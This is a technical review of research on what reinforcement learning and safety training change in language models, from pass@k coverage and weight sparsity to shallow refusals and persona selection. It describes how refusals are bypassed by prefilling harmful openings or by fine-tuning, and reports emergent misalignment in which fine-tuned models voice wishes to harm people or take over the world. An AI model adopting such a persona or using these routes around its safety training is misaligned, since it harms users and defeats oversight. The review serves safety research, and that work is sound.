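pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four samples, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. The table shows invented success rates for a test with two problems.

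| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training more than quadrupled the average score, but it also made a rare solution so much rarer that 256 attempts usually miss it.

### The case for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions of these models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. They used six tests, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and took up to 1,024 samples per problem. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images.

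The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples, which would probably have helped them.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a range of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

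A model can get a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore filtered out AIME problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

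Their standard for a valid solution may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct is for a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The solution has the right equation but gives one total as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct.

They also checked whether the trained model's solutions were likely under the base model. For two AIME problems, those solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of its own more typical solutions. Two problems are a small sample, and a low average loss per token does not mean the base model would often write the whole solution.

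Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH to see how coverage changes during training. They tested it on those problems, 821 other Omni-MATH problems, and MATH500.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
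| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while coverage fell mainly after that. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, training went through the 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps. Some of the loss in coverage may therefore be due to repeating a small dataset.

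The same experiments do not support the stronger claim that base models always do better at large k. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms. At k = 256, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH500, and three did on the new Omni-MATH problems. The margins are too small to show that training either added or removed ability.

Ideal selection would not reduce coverage, because the KL-penalised optimum raises the odds of a correct answer on every problem, which should raise pass@k too. The narrowing must come from how real training departs from that ideal. For example, updates on one problem can make rare correct solutions to another even rarer. A small KL penalty did not prevent this, leaving pass@1 about the same and pass@128 much lower.

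Less varied sampling explained only part of the trained model's lower coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved but remained below the base model's.

The test can detect an expansion. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can add reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning uses those already in the base model.

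### The case for new ability

One reply is that the runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, and its researchers concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run took more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so any gain is relative to that model, not a base model.

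Other researchers built artificial tasks so that they would know what a model had learned before reinforcement learning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f moves the first letter to the end and g reverses the string, f turns "abcd" into "bcda" and g turns that into "adcb". The researchers first taught a model the separate functions by next-token training, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine two of them.

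The model learned combinations it had not seen, including some of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. In a post on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. They argue that pass@k makes training look like mere reranking only on tasks where the base model already does well.

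In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they could trace every step it took. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts worked well at first but then levelled off.

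*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) is the most systematic of these studies and varied both phases of training. The researchers trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic story problems, each requiring a known number of operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and GRPO was then applied to problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

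| Test problems | Base model | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | almost all solved within 128 attempts | higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 operations | some solved within 128 attempts | higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | almost none solved within 128 attempts | higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 operations |

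The largest gain in pass@128, 42 percentage points, required training problems slightly beyond what the base model could do reliably. Gains were smaller or absent when the problems were too easy or too hard.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of a second kind of story, which appeared only in its simplest form. When these stories made up none or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's arithmetic to them. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning therefore needed the model to have seen such stories in pretraining, but a small share of simple examples was enough.

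A higher pass@128 can count as a new ability or as better selection, depending partly on whether one looks at whole problems or single steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves a 15-step problem with probability 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.05%, and its pass@128 is about 6%. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 46% of the time and its pass@128 is almost 100%. With a budget of 128 samples, that is a new ability to solve the problem, but it comes from selecting more reliably among steps the model could already produce.

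Learning to combine skills is harder to explain in this way, because knowing when and how to apply one step to the result of another may itself be the missing skill. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found evidence of models learning to combine steps in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models handled more numbers than they had seen in training and new arrangements of the calculation, but they remained unreliable on some deep, lopsided arrangements.

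### Where the results conflict

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. Zhang and colleagues also found no gain in pass@128 on well-covered problems. Yuan's and Abdulsalam's results come from tasks on which the starting model did badly.

The effect of longer training is less clear. Coverage shrank over 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' experiment, while ProRL reported that it grew over a much longer run. But ProRL also used a far wider range of problems, started from a different model and changed the training method, so the number of steps is only one possible explanation for the difference.

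Papers disagree on whether reinforcement learning can teach composition from scratch. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that it can if the training problems require composition. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of three to five algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning helped if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues.

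One possible reason is how often the model succeeds by chance at the start. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% after 80 million tokens of reinforcement learning. When supervised training on composed examples came first, it brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget. For chains of functions that keep the string's length, the figures were 48% and 61%. A model that almost never gets a four-step chain right receives almost no useful rewards, but it may solve two-step chains by chance often enough to learn from them.

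Results on more realistic tasks also vary. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved individual mathematical skills, but the models mostly failed on problems that required combining two of them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, and they could combine skills in new ways. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that parts of a program are easier to combine than steps of a mathematical strategy. In both studies, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

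*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion weights on pairs of linked mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. Over eight attempts, the smallest model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems, and the largest averaged 78%, compared with 58%. These averages show that the models solved the chains more reliably, but the untrained models might still have solved the same problems given more attempts.

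### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning also appears to change few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, including DPO. Training left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning.

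The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank in the four models for which the paper reports it. A change can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of the entries, but the change has rank 4,096 because none of its rows is a linear combination of the others. LoRA instead restricts the rank of the change but can alter every entry.

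Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did slightly better than those from the first runs. All their weights matched those of the first models to within 0.0001, but this is a loose test, because any weight that the original training had moved by less than 0.0001 would match even if it stayed at its starting value.

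The share of weights left unchanged depended more on whether the training text resembled the model's own than on KL penalties, which did not cause the sparsity. With GRPO, 69.8% of weights were unchanged with a KL penalty and a limit on gradient size, and 68.8% without them. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% unchanged in one case, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. This fits the broader token shifts after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

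### How rounding hides small updates

The count also depends on how computers store the weights. Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. The format can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between any power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than about 0.00006 rounds back to the old value.

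With Adam and a learning rate of 0.000001, a common choice in reinforcement learning, one update changes a weight by roughly 0.000001 at most. If the program stored only the bfloat16 value, the weight would never change. Most programs therefore keep a second, 32-bit copy in which small changes add up. Even then, the bfloat16 value changes only after about 61 updates in the same direction. If the weight instead follows a random walk, it takes about 61², or 3,700, updates. After a few hundred updates, most weights of this size could look unchanged in bfloat16 even though all their 32-bit copies had changed.

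Measurements support this explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that the gradients were dense and that sparsity depended mainly on the learning rate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined a 30-billion-weight model in five training settings and found that the sparsity came from the conversion to bfloat16 rather than from the 32-bit updates. Shenfeld's group also found that training entirely in 32-bit precision removed the sparsity but did not improve performance.

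Zhu and colleagues recounted the unchanged weights with a method suited to bfloat16. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so their count could include weights that had changed.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Supervised, mixed subjects | 2.8% |
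| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen 1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen 1.5B | ProRL | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen 1.5B | Second version of ProRL | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 14B base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 91.7% |

Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but the long ProRL runs changed more than 60% of them.

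Zhu and colleagues do not think precision is the whole explanation, because their training software also kept 32-bit copies of the weights. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In one attention matrix, the overlap between two runs (weights changed in both, divided by weights changed in either) averaged 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. When the researchers rotated or reordered parts of a pretrained layer without changing the model's outputs, the overlap in that layer fell to the level expected by chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates.

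The updates tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions, which supervised fine-tuning altered more. They landed more often on small weights. Rounding partly explains this, since the bfloat16 value of a 0.002 weight changes after about 8 updates in the same direction instead of 61. But the researchers also tested the pattern by freezing weights. Training only the small weights and those outside the strongest directions, about 70% of the total, closely followed the course of ordinary training. Training only the half that contributes most to the strongest directions worked worst.

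The sparsity is real despite the rounding. The model computes its answers with the bfloat16 weights, so a change that exists only in the 32-bit copy does not affect the answers. But the number of changed weights is a poor measure of training's effect, because a higher learning rate or a finer number format can raise it without improving the model.

Another measure of smallness is how many numbers training has to adjust. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, which included the run with 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning kept 90% of the improvement on harder tests such as AIME while training a thousandth as many numbers. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Their method spreads each trained number over many weights, so an update can change far more weights than full reinforcement learning does and still take only a few bytes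 to describe.

### Staying close to the starting outputs

*RL's Razor* offers a reason why reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, a task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning tends towards those with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can end arbitrarily far from that model, depending on the training examples.

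Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, with starting probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own attempts and at first gives the common answer a hundred times as often, so it gets nearly all its rewards for that answer. Learning to always give it means a divergence, KL(trained ‖ starting), of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the model is instead fine-tuned on supervised examples that contain only the rare answer, imitating them means a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

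Shenfeld and colleagues found that language models and robot-control models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier skills than supervised models that did equally well on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit between divergence and forgetting in their experiments as R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This is consistent with the loss of coverage in Yue and colleagues' results. A model can keep its skills in other subjects and still lose rare ways of solving the problems it trained on. The tendency toward common solutions helps explain both the skills it keeps and the solutions it loses.

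### From short runs to large ones

Developers have greatly increased the scale of reinforcement learning since the first of these experiments. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. By the company's figures, this took about 101,000 processor hours, or about 4% of the 2.66 million used to pretrain the base model. In December 2025, DeepSeek put the post-training budget of DeepSeek-V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

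These shares are not strictly comparable, because the DeepSeek-V3.2 share covers all of post-training and the other two cover only reinforcement learning. They also do not measure how much training the weights received, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at problems.

The number of training attempts matters for the dispute over new ability. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used 128 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem. This makes about 460,000 attempts, or 230 for each of the 2,000 training problems, slightly fewer than the 256 samples per problem in their test. A run of that size has little chance of finding and reinforcing a solution that 256 samples from the base model would miss. With a million attempts at a problem, a solution with a one-in-a-million probability per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once,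 and training can then make it more common. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model, and they suggested that richer interaction with an environment might help.

The weight measurements from short runs are also an uncertain guide to longer ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of unchanged weights in one run fell at first and then levelled off at around 80%. R1-Zero still had 86% unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, while ProRL had less than 40% after more than 3,000. These two figures are hard to compare because they were counted differently and R1-Zero is hundreds of times larger, and larger models tended to change a smaller share of their weights. DeepSeek also published R1-Zero's weights in an 8-bit format, even coarser than bfloat16, which may have hidden more of the change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that longer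 training changed more weights, but accuracy went up and down instead of rising with the number of changed weights.

The pattern of where the changes fall may carry over better. Zhu and colleagues found that the changes also avoided the strongest directions in models trained to search the web, fix software and carry out other multi-step tasks, though these were still open models of about 8 billion weights. Coverage could be tested at a larger scale with existing models, because DeepSeek has published both R1-Zero and its base model.

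## Safety training and character: how deep the changes go

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge needed to answer them. Researchers often call such safety training shallow, but they may mean that it changes little beyond the first tokens of a reply, that it works through a few directions in the model's internal states and leaves the sources of bad behaviour in place, or that later training can easily undo it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

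### The first tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far safety training reaches into a reply. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from another model. At each position k in an answer, they calculated the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the aligned model and its base model:

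D(π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁))

Here x is the instruction and the y's are the tokens of the harmful answer so far. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After those first few tokens, the aligned model's predictions for the rest of the harmful answer were similar to the base model's.

The token-shift test showed the same decline in divergence for ordinary answers, but the decline matters more for safety training because the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues showed this by supplying the opening words of a refusal to base models that had no safety training, then using GPT-4 to judge how many of the replies were harmful.

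| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base, harmful replies | Gemma 7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When a reply opens with a refusal, a base model continues refusing because people do so in the pretraining text. Safety training can therefore get most of its measured effect by making a few stock openings more probable, which selects a behavior the model already has. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to these harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Selecting existing behavior may also explain why LIMA needed only 13 safety examples to respond safely to most sensitive prompts.

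The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose a model produces the first token of a harmful answer 50% of the time, and the rest follows 80% of the time, so the model gives the whole answer 40% of the time. If training cuts the first probability to 0.01% and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the answer only 0.008% of the time. But if a reply does begin with that token, the model still completes the harmful answer 80% of the time.

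Qi and colleagues think ordinary safety training changes little beyond the opening of a response, for two reasons. People who write example responses do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly all of its attempts with a refusal, it rarely receives a penalty for what it would write after a different opening.

Their remedy was to supply the missing examples by writing 256 in which a harmful instruction leads to a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier responses. These harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss. The table shows how often Llama 2's chat version went on to give a harmful reply after a harmful opening.

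| Length of the harmful opening | Original chat model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The model became only slightly less useful, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. So the shallowness came from the choice of examples, not from a fixed limit on fine-tuning. Even the original chat model was not shallow in the strictest sense, because 43% of its replies were not harmful after 40 harmful tokens, though the model might have failed to finish some of those answers anyway.

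The first tokens also matter when someone fine-tunes an aligned model for another purpose. Such training can weaken safeguards even when the data are harmless. After fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful replies to 23.4% of the test instructions, up from 1.5%. Qi and colleagues reduced this to 3.2% with a loss that multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by

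wₜ = 2σ(βₜ[ln π_aligned(yₜ) − ln π_θ(yₜ)])

The weight wₜ starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model makes the token more probable than the aligned model did. If a token has become ten times as probable, the weight is about 0.02 when βₜ is 2 and 0.89 when βₜ is 0.1. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could change freely only after the first five tokens. It learned to summarise almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7.

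Later work also found that how deep the changes go depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 by 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

Deep into a harmful reply, where safety training has little effect on the next token, the model's internal states can still indicate that the reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at various points in a harmful reply. A linear classifier on the internal states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly the further the reply had gone, though the signal was much weaker at the last token of the reply itself.

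### Routing around the sources of toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a model before and after preference training. They used GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers. Each layer has a feed-forward part with 4,096 units, which adds the following to the internal state x:

Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

The vector kᵢ determines which states activate unit i, and vᵢ is what the unit adds when active. The function g is close to zero for inactive units and rises for active ones.

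To find the units behind toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 562,000 online comments labeled for toxicity, which gave them a direction in the internal states that marks toxic text. They then picked the units whose vᵢ pointed closest to that direction, many of which made insults and swear words more probable. Subtracting the classifier's direction from the last layer's state lowered the toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.245, as scored by an automatic detector, without further training of the model.

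Next they applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. Toxicity fell to 0.208 on the same 1,199 test prompts. Using a single direction had therefore reduced toxicity about 85% as much as DPO did.

Training barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, which for vectors of equal length means a relative weight distance of at most 14%, and the average "norm difference" was below 0.00001. The toxic units kept the same vᵢ but were less active, because earlier layers now shifted x away from the states that activate them, in much the same direction for every prompt.

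This shift came from many tiny weight changes, mostly in units that were inactive on the test prompts. The function g gives an inactive unit a slightly negative output, so moving its vᵢ one way pushes x the other way. Suppose 10,000 units each have an output of −0.05, and training moves each vᵢ by 0.001 against the desired direction. Together they shift x by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.5 in the desired direction. A simple change in the internal states can therefore be spread over many weights.

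Because the toxic units were intact, a large change to seven of them brought toxicity back to 0.458. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. The experiment covers one small model and one narrow kind of bad behaviour, so it does not show that the extensive safety training of current assistants works the same way.

Ordinary fine-tuning may leave old abilities in place by a different route. According to Lee and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model fine-tuned on artificial tasks learned "wrappers" in its late layers, which are thin additions that adapt what the earlier layers compute. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes in their own model were more spread out because DPO penalises departures from the original model, but they did not test this by varying the penalty. The explanation is far from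 certain, since a KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed in reinforcement learning.

### The pull back towards earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs in series, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their theory, further training disturbs a model's fit to each earlier dataset i by an amount that is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

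|Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ ≈ the same value for every i

If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and alignment used 20 million, a later disturbance should damage the model's fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation treats the model as an ideal compressor of all the data together, but real models are trained on the datasets one after another, so the formula is more of an analogy than a prediction for a particular model.

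In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then trained the first checkpoint on answers generated by the third, and the third on answers generated by the first. If models resist alignment, training the third checkpoint back toward the first should be easier than training the first toward the third. The table gives the training losses for Llama 2 7B.

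| Original fine-tuning data | Third checkpoint trained back to the first | First checkpoint trained forward to the third |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| TruthfulQA, factual questions | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| BeaverTails, safety | 0.285 | 0.288 |

Training back towards the earlier checkpoint gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. But the gap was tiny in some, including this safety comparison. Loss also reflects both how unpredictable the text is and how far the model's predictions are from it. If the earlier checkpoint's answers were more predictable, the loss would be lower even without any pull towards pretraining.

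The second experiment is easier to interpret. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on more positive reviews produced more positive text at first, but they became less positive faster and ended up less positive than the others. The decline then levelled off. Training on safe and then unsafe conversations had the same effect. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

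Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation based on the fine-tuning updates themselves. Supervised training raises the probability of the tokens in the data and lowers that of whatever the model currently predicts instead. Take the simplest case, in which a reply is one token and each token's score changes independently. Let a be the total probability of safe replies. Let sᵢ and uᵢ be the probabilities of token i among the safe and the unsafe replies, and tᵢ its share of the training data. A small update then changes a in proportion to

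a(1 − a) × [−a Σsᵢ² + (1 − a) Σuᵢ² + Σ(sᵢ − uᵢ)tᵢ]

The last sum is the effect of the new data. The first two make up what Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current behaviour. The sum of squares is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0.1 if it is split equally among ten.

Suppose 90% of replies are safe and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every safe reply is the same stock refusal, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the safe replies are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only −0.08. The formula predicts that narrow, repetitive safety training is easier to reverse. It also predicts a rebound in the opposite direction when most replies are unsafe.

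The first prediction agreed with experiments in which Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on refusals of varying diversity. Among equally safe models, those trained on the most uniform refusals lost their safety fastest, even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. The second prediction also held, and models trained on misaligned responses returned to normal after a little training on harmless data. The researchers could not measure the forces directly in networks of this size, so the experiments support only the direction of each effect.

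Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until their scores were close to the original baseline, and then trained them towards it again. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour in the third, an effect the elasticity account leaves out. Two models with equal scores could therefore respond differently to the same further training. The reversal had removed the behaviour but not all the changes from the first round, so "easily undone" is only partly right. This applies to bad behaviour as well, and the researchers warn against relying on behaviour alone to check whether a model is safe. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and larger training runs may cause deeper changes.

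### When a small change has broad effects

Even if safety training is shallow in all these ways, a small amount of fine-tuning can have broad effects. In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some of their replies expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

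A smaller update can change a model's behavior more broadly than a larger one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with LoRA updates of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-1 update trains 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many as the matrix contains. In the model with 32 billion weights, broad misconduct fell steadily as the rank rose, almost to zero, while the share of insecure code went up.

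The paper's explanation is that a higher rank gives the model enough freedom to learn only the narrow skill. At a low rank, the model has very few numbers to adjust, so a general change in behavior may be the easiest way to fit the examples. Smaller Qwen2.5 models did not show the pattern, so it may not hold for low-rank training in general.

The wording of the training prompts can matter even more. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The number and content of the target outputs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reason the prompts give for writing the code.

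Where misconduct appears after narrow fine-tuning also depends partly on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal states on a set of test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From these states they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked even with the states of the pretrained model, before it had become an assistant.

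### Choosing a character from pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, explains emergent misalignment by what a base model learns about people. To predict a novel, a speech or a forum argument, a base model has to model how the writer or character would continue. The paper proposes that a language model learns to simulate many such characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It presents this as an older idea, and contributes a name for it and a survey of the evidence.

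On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. For a prompt x, a response y and a possible character c, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 99.9% probability that the Assistant is conscientious and 0.1% that it is malicious. If the prompt doesn't ask for insecure code, a conscientious Assistant writes it 1% of the time and a malicious one 50%. If the prompt does ask for it, the figures are 90% and 95%.

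| Insecure examples | Probability of malice, code not requested | Probability of malice, code requested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.12% |

This explains both the breadth of emergent misalignment and the effect of inoculation prompting. It also shows why a small change need not be shallow. Singling out a character with a probability of 0.1% takes only about ten bits of information, but the character affects every later conversation. Real fine-tuning needs far more than three examples, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

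Some of their evidence comes from other surprising cases of generalisation. One model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Another was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

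Other researchers found more direct evidence inside an emergently misaligned GPT-4o. Turning one internal feature up or down strengthened or suppressed the misconduct. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning created the misconduct from scratch.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in the model's internal states corresponding to character traits were present within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and that most of them could still steer the finished assistant's behaviour. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed, with most of the suppression at the DPO stage, but did not erase the directions. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers could detect emotion in the internal states of base models as accurately as in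 those of instruction-tuned models.

These results show that the raw material for a character exists before post-training, but they are weaker evidence that the Assistant consists only of that material. Marks and colleagues point out that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

### What selection does not explain

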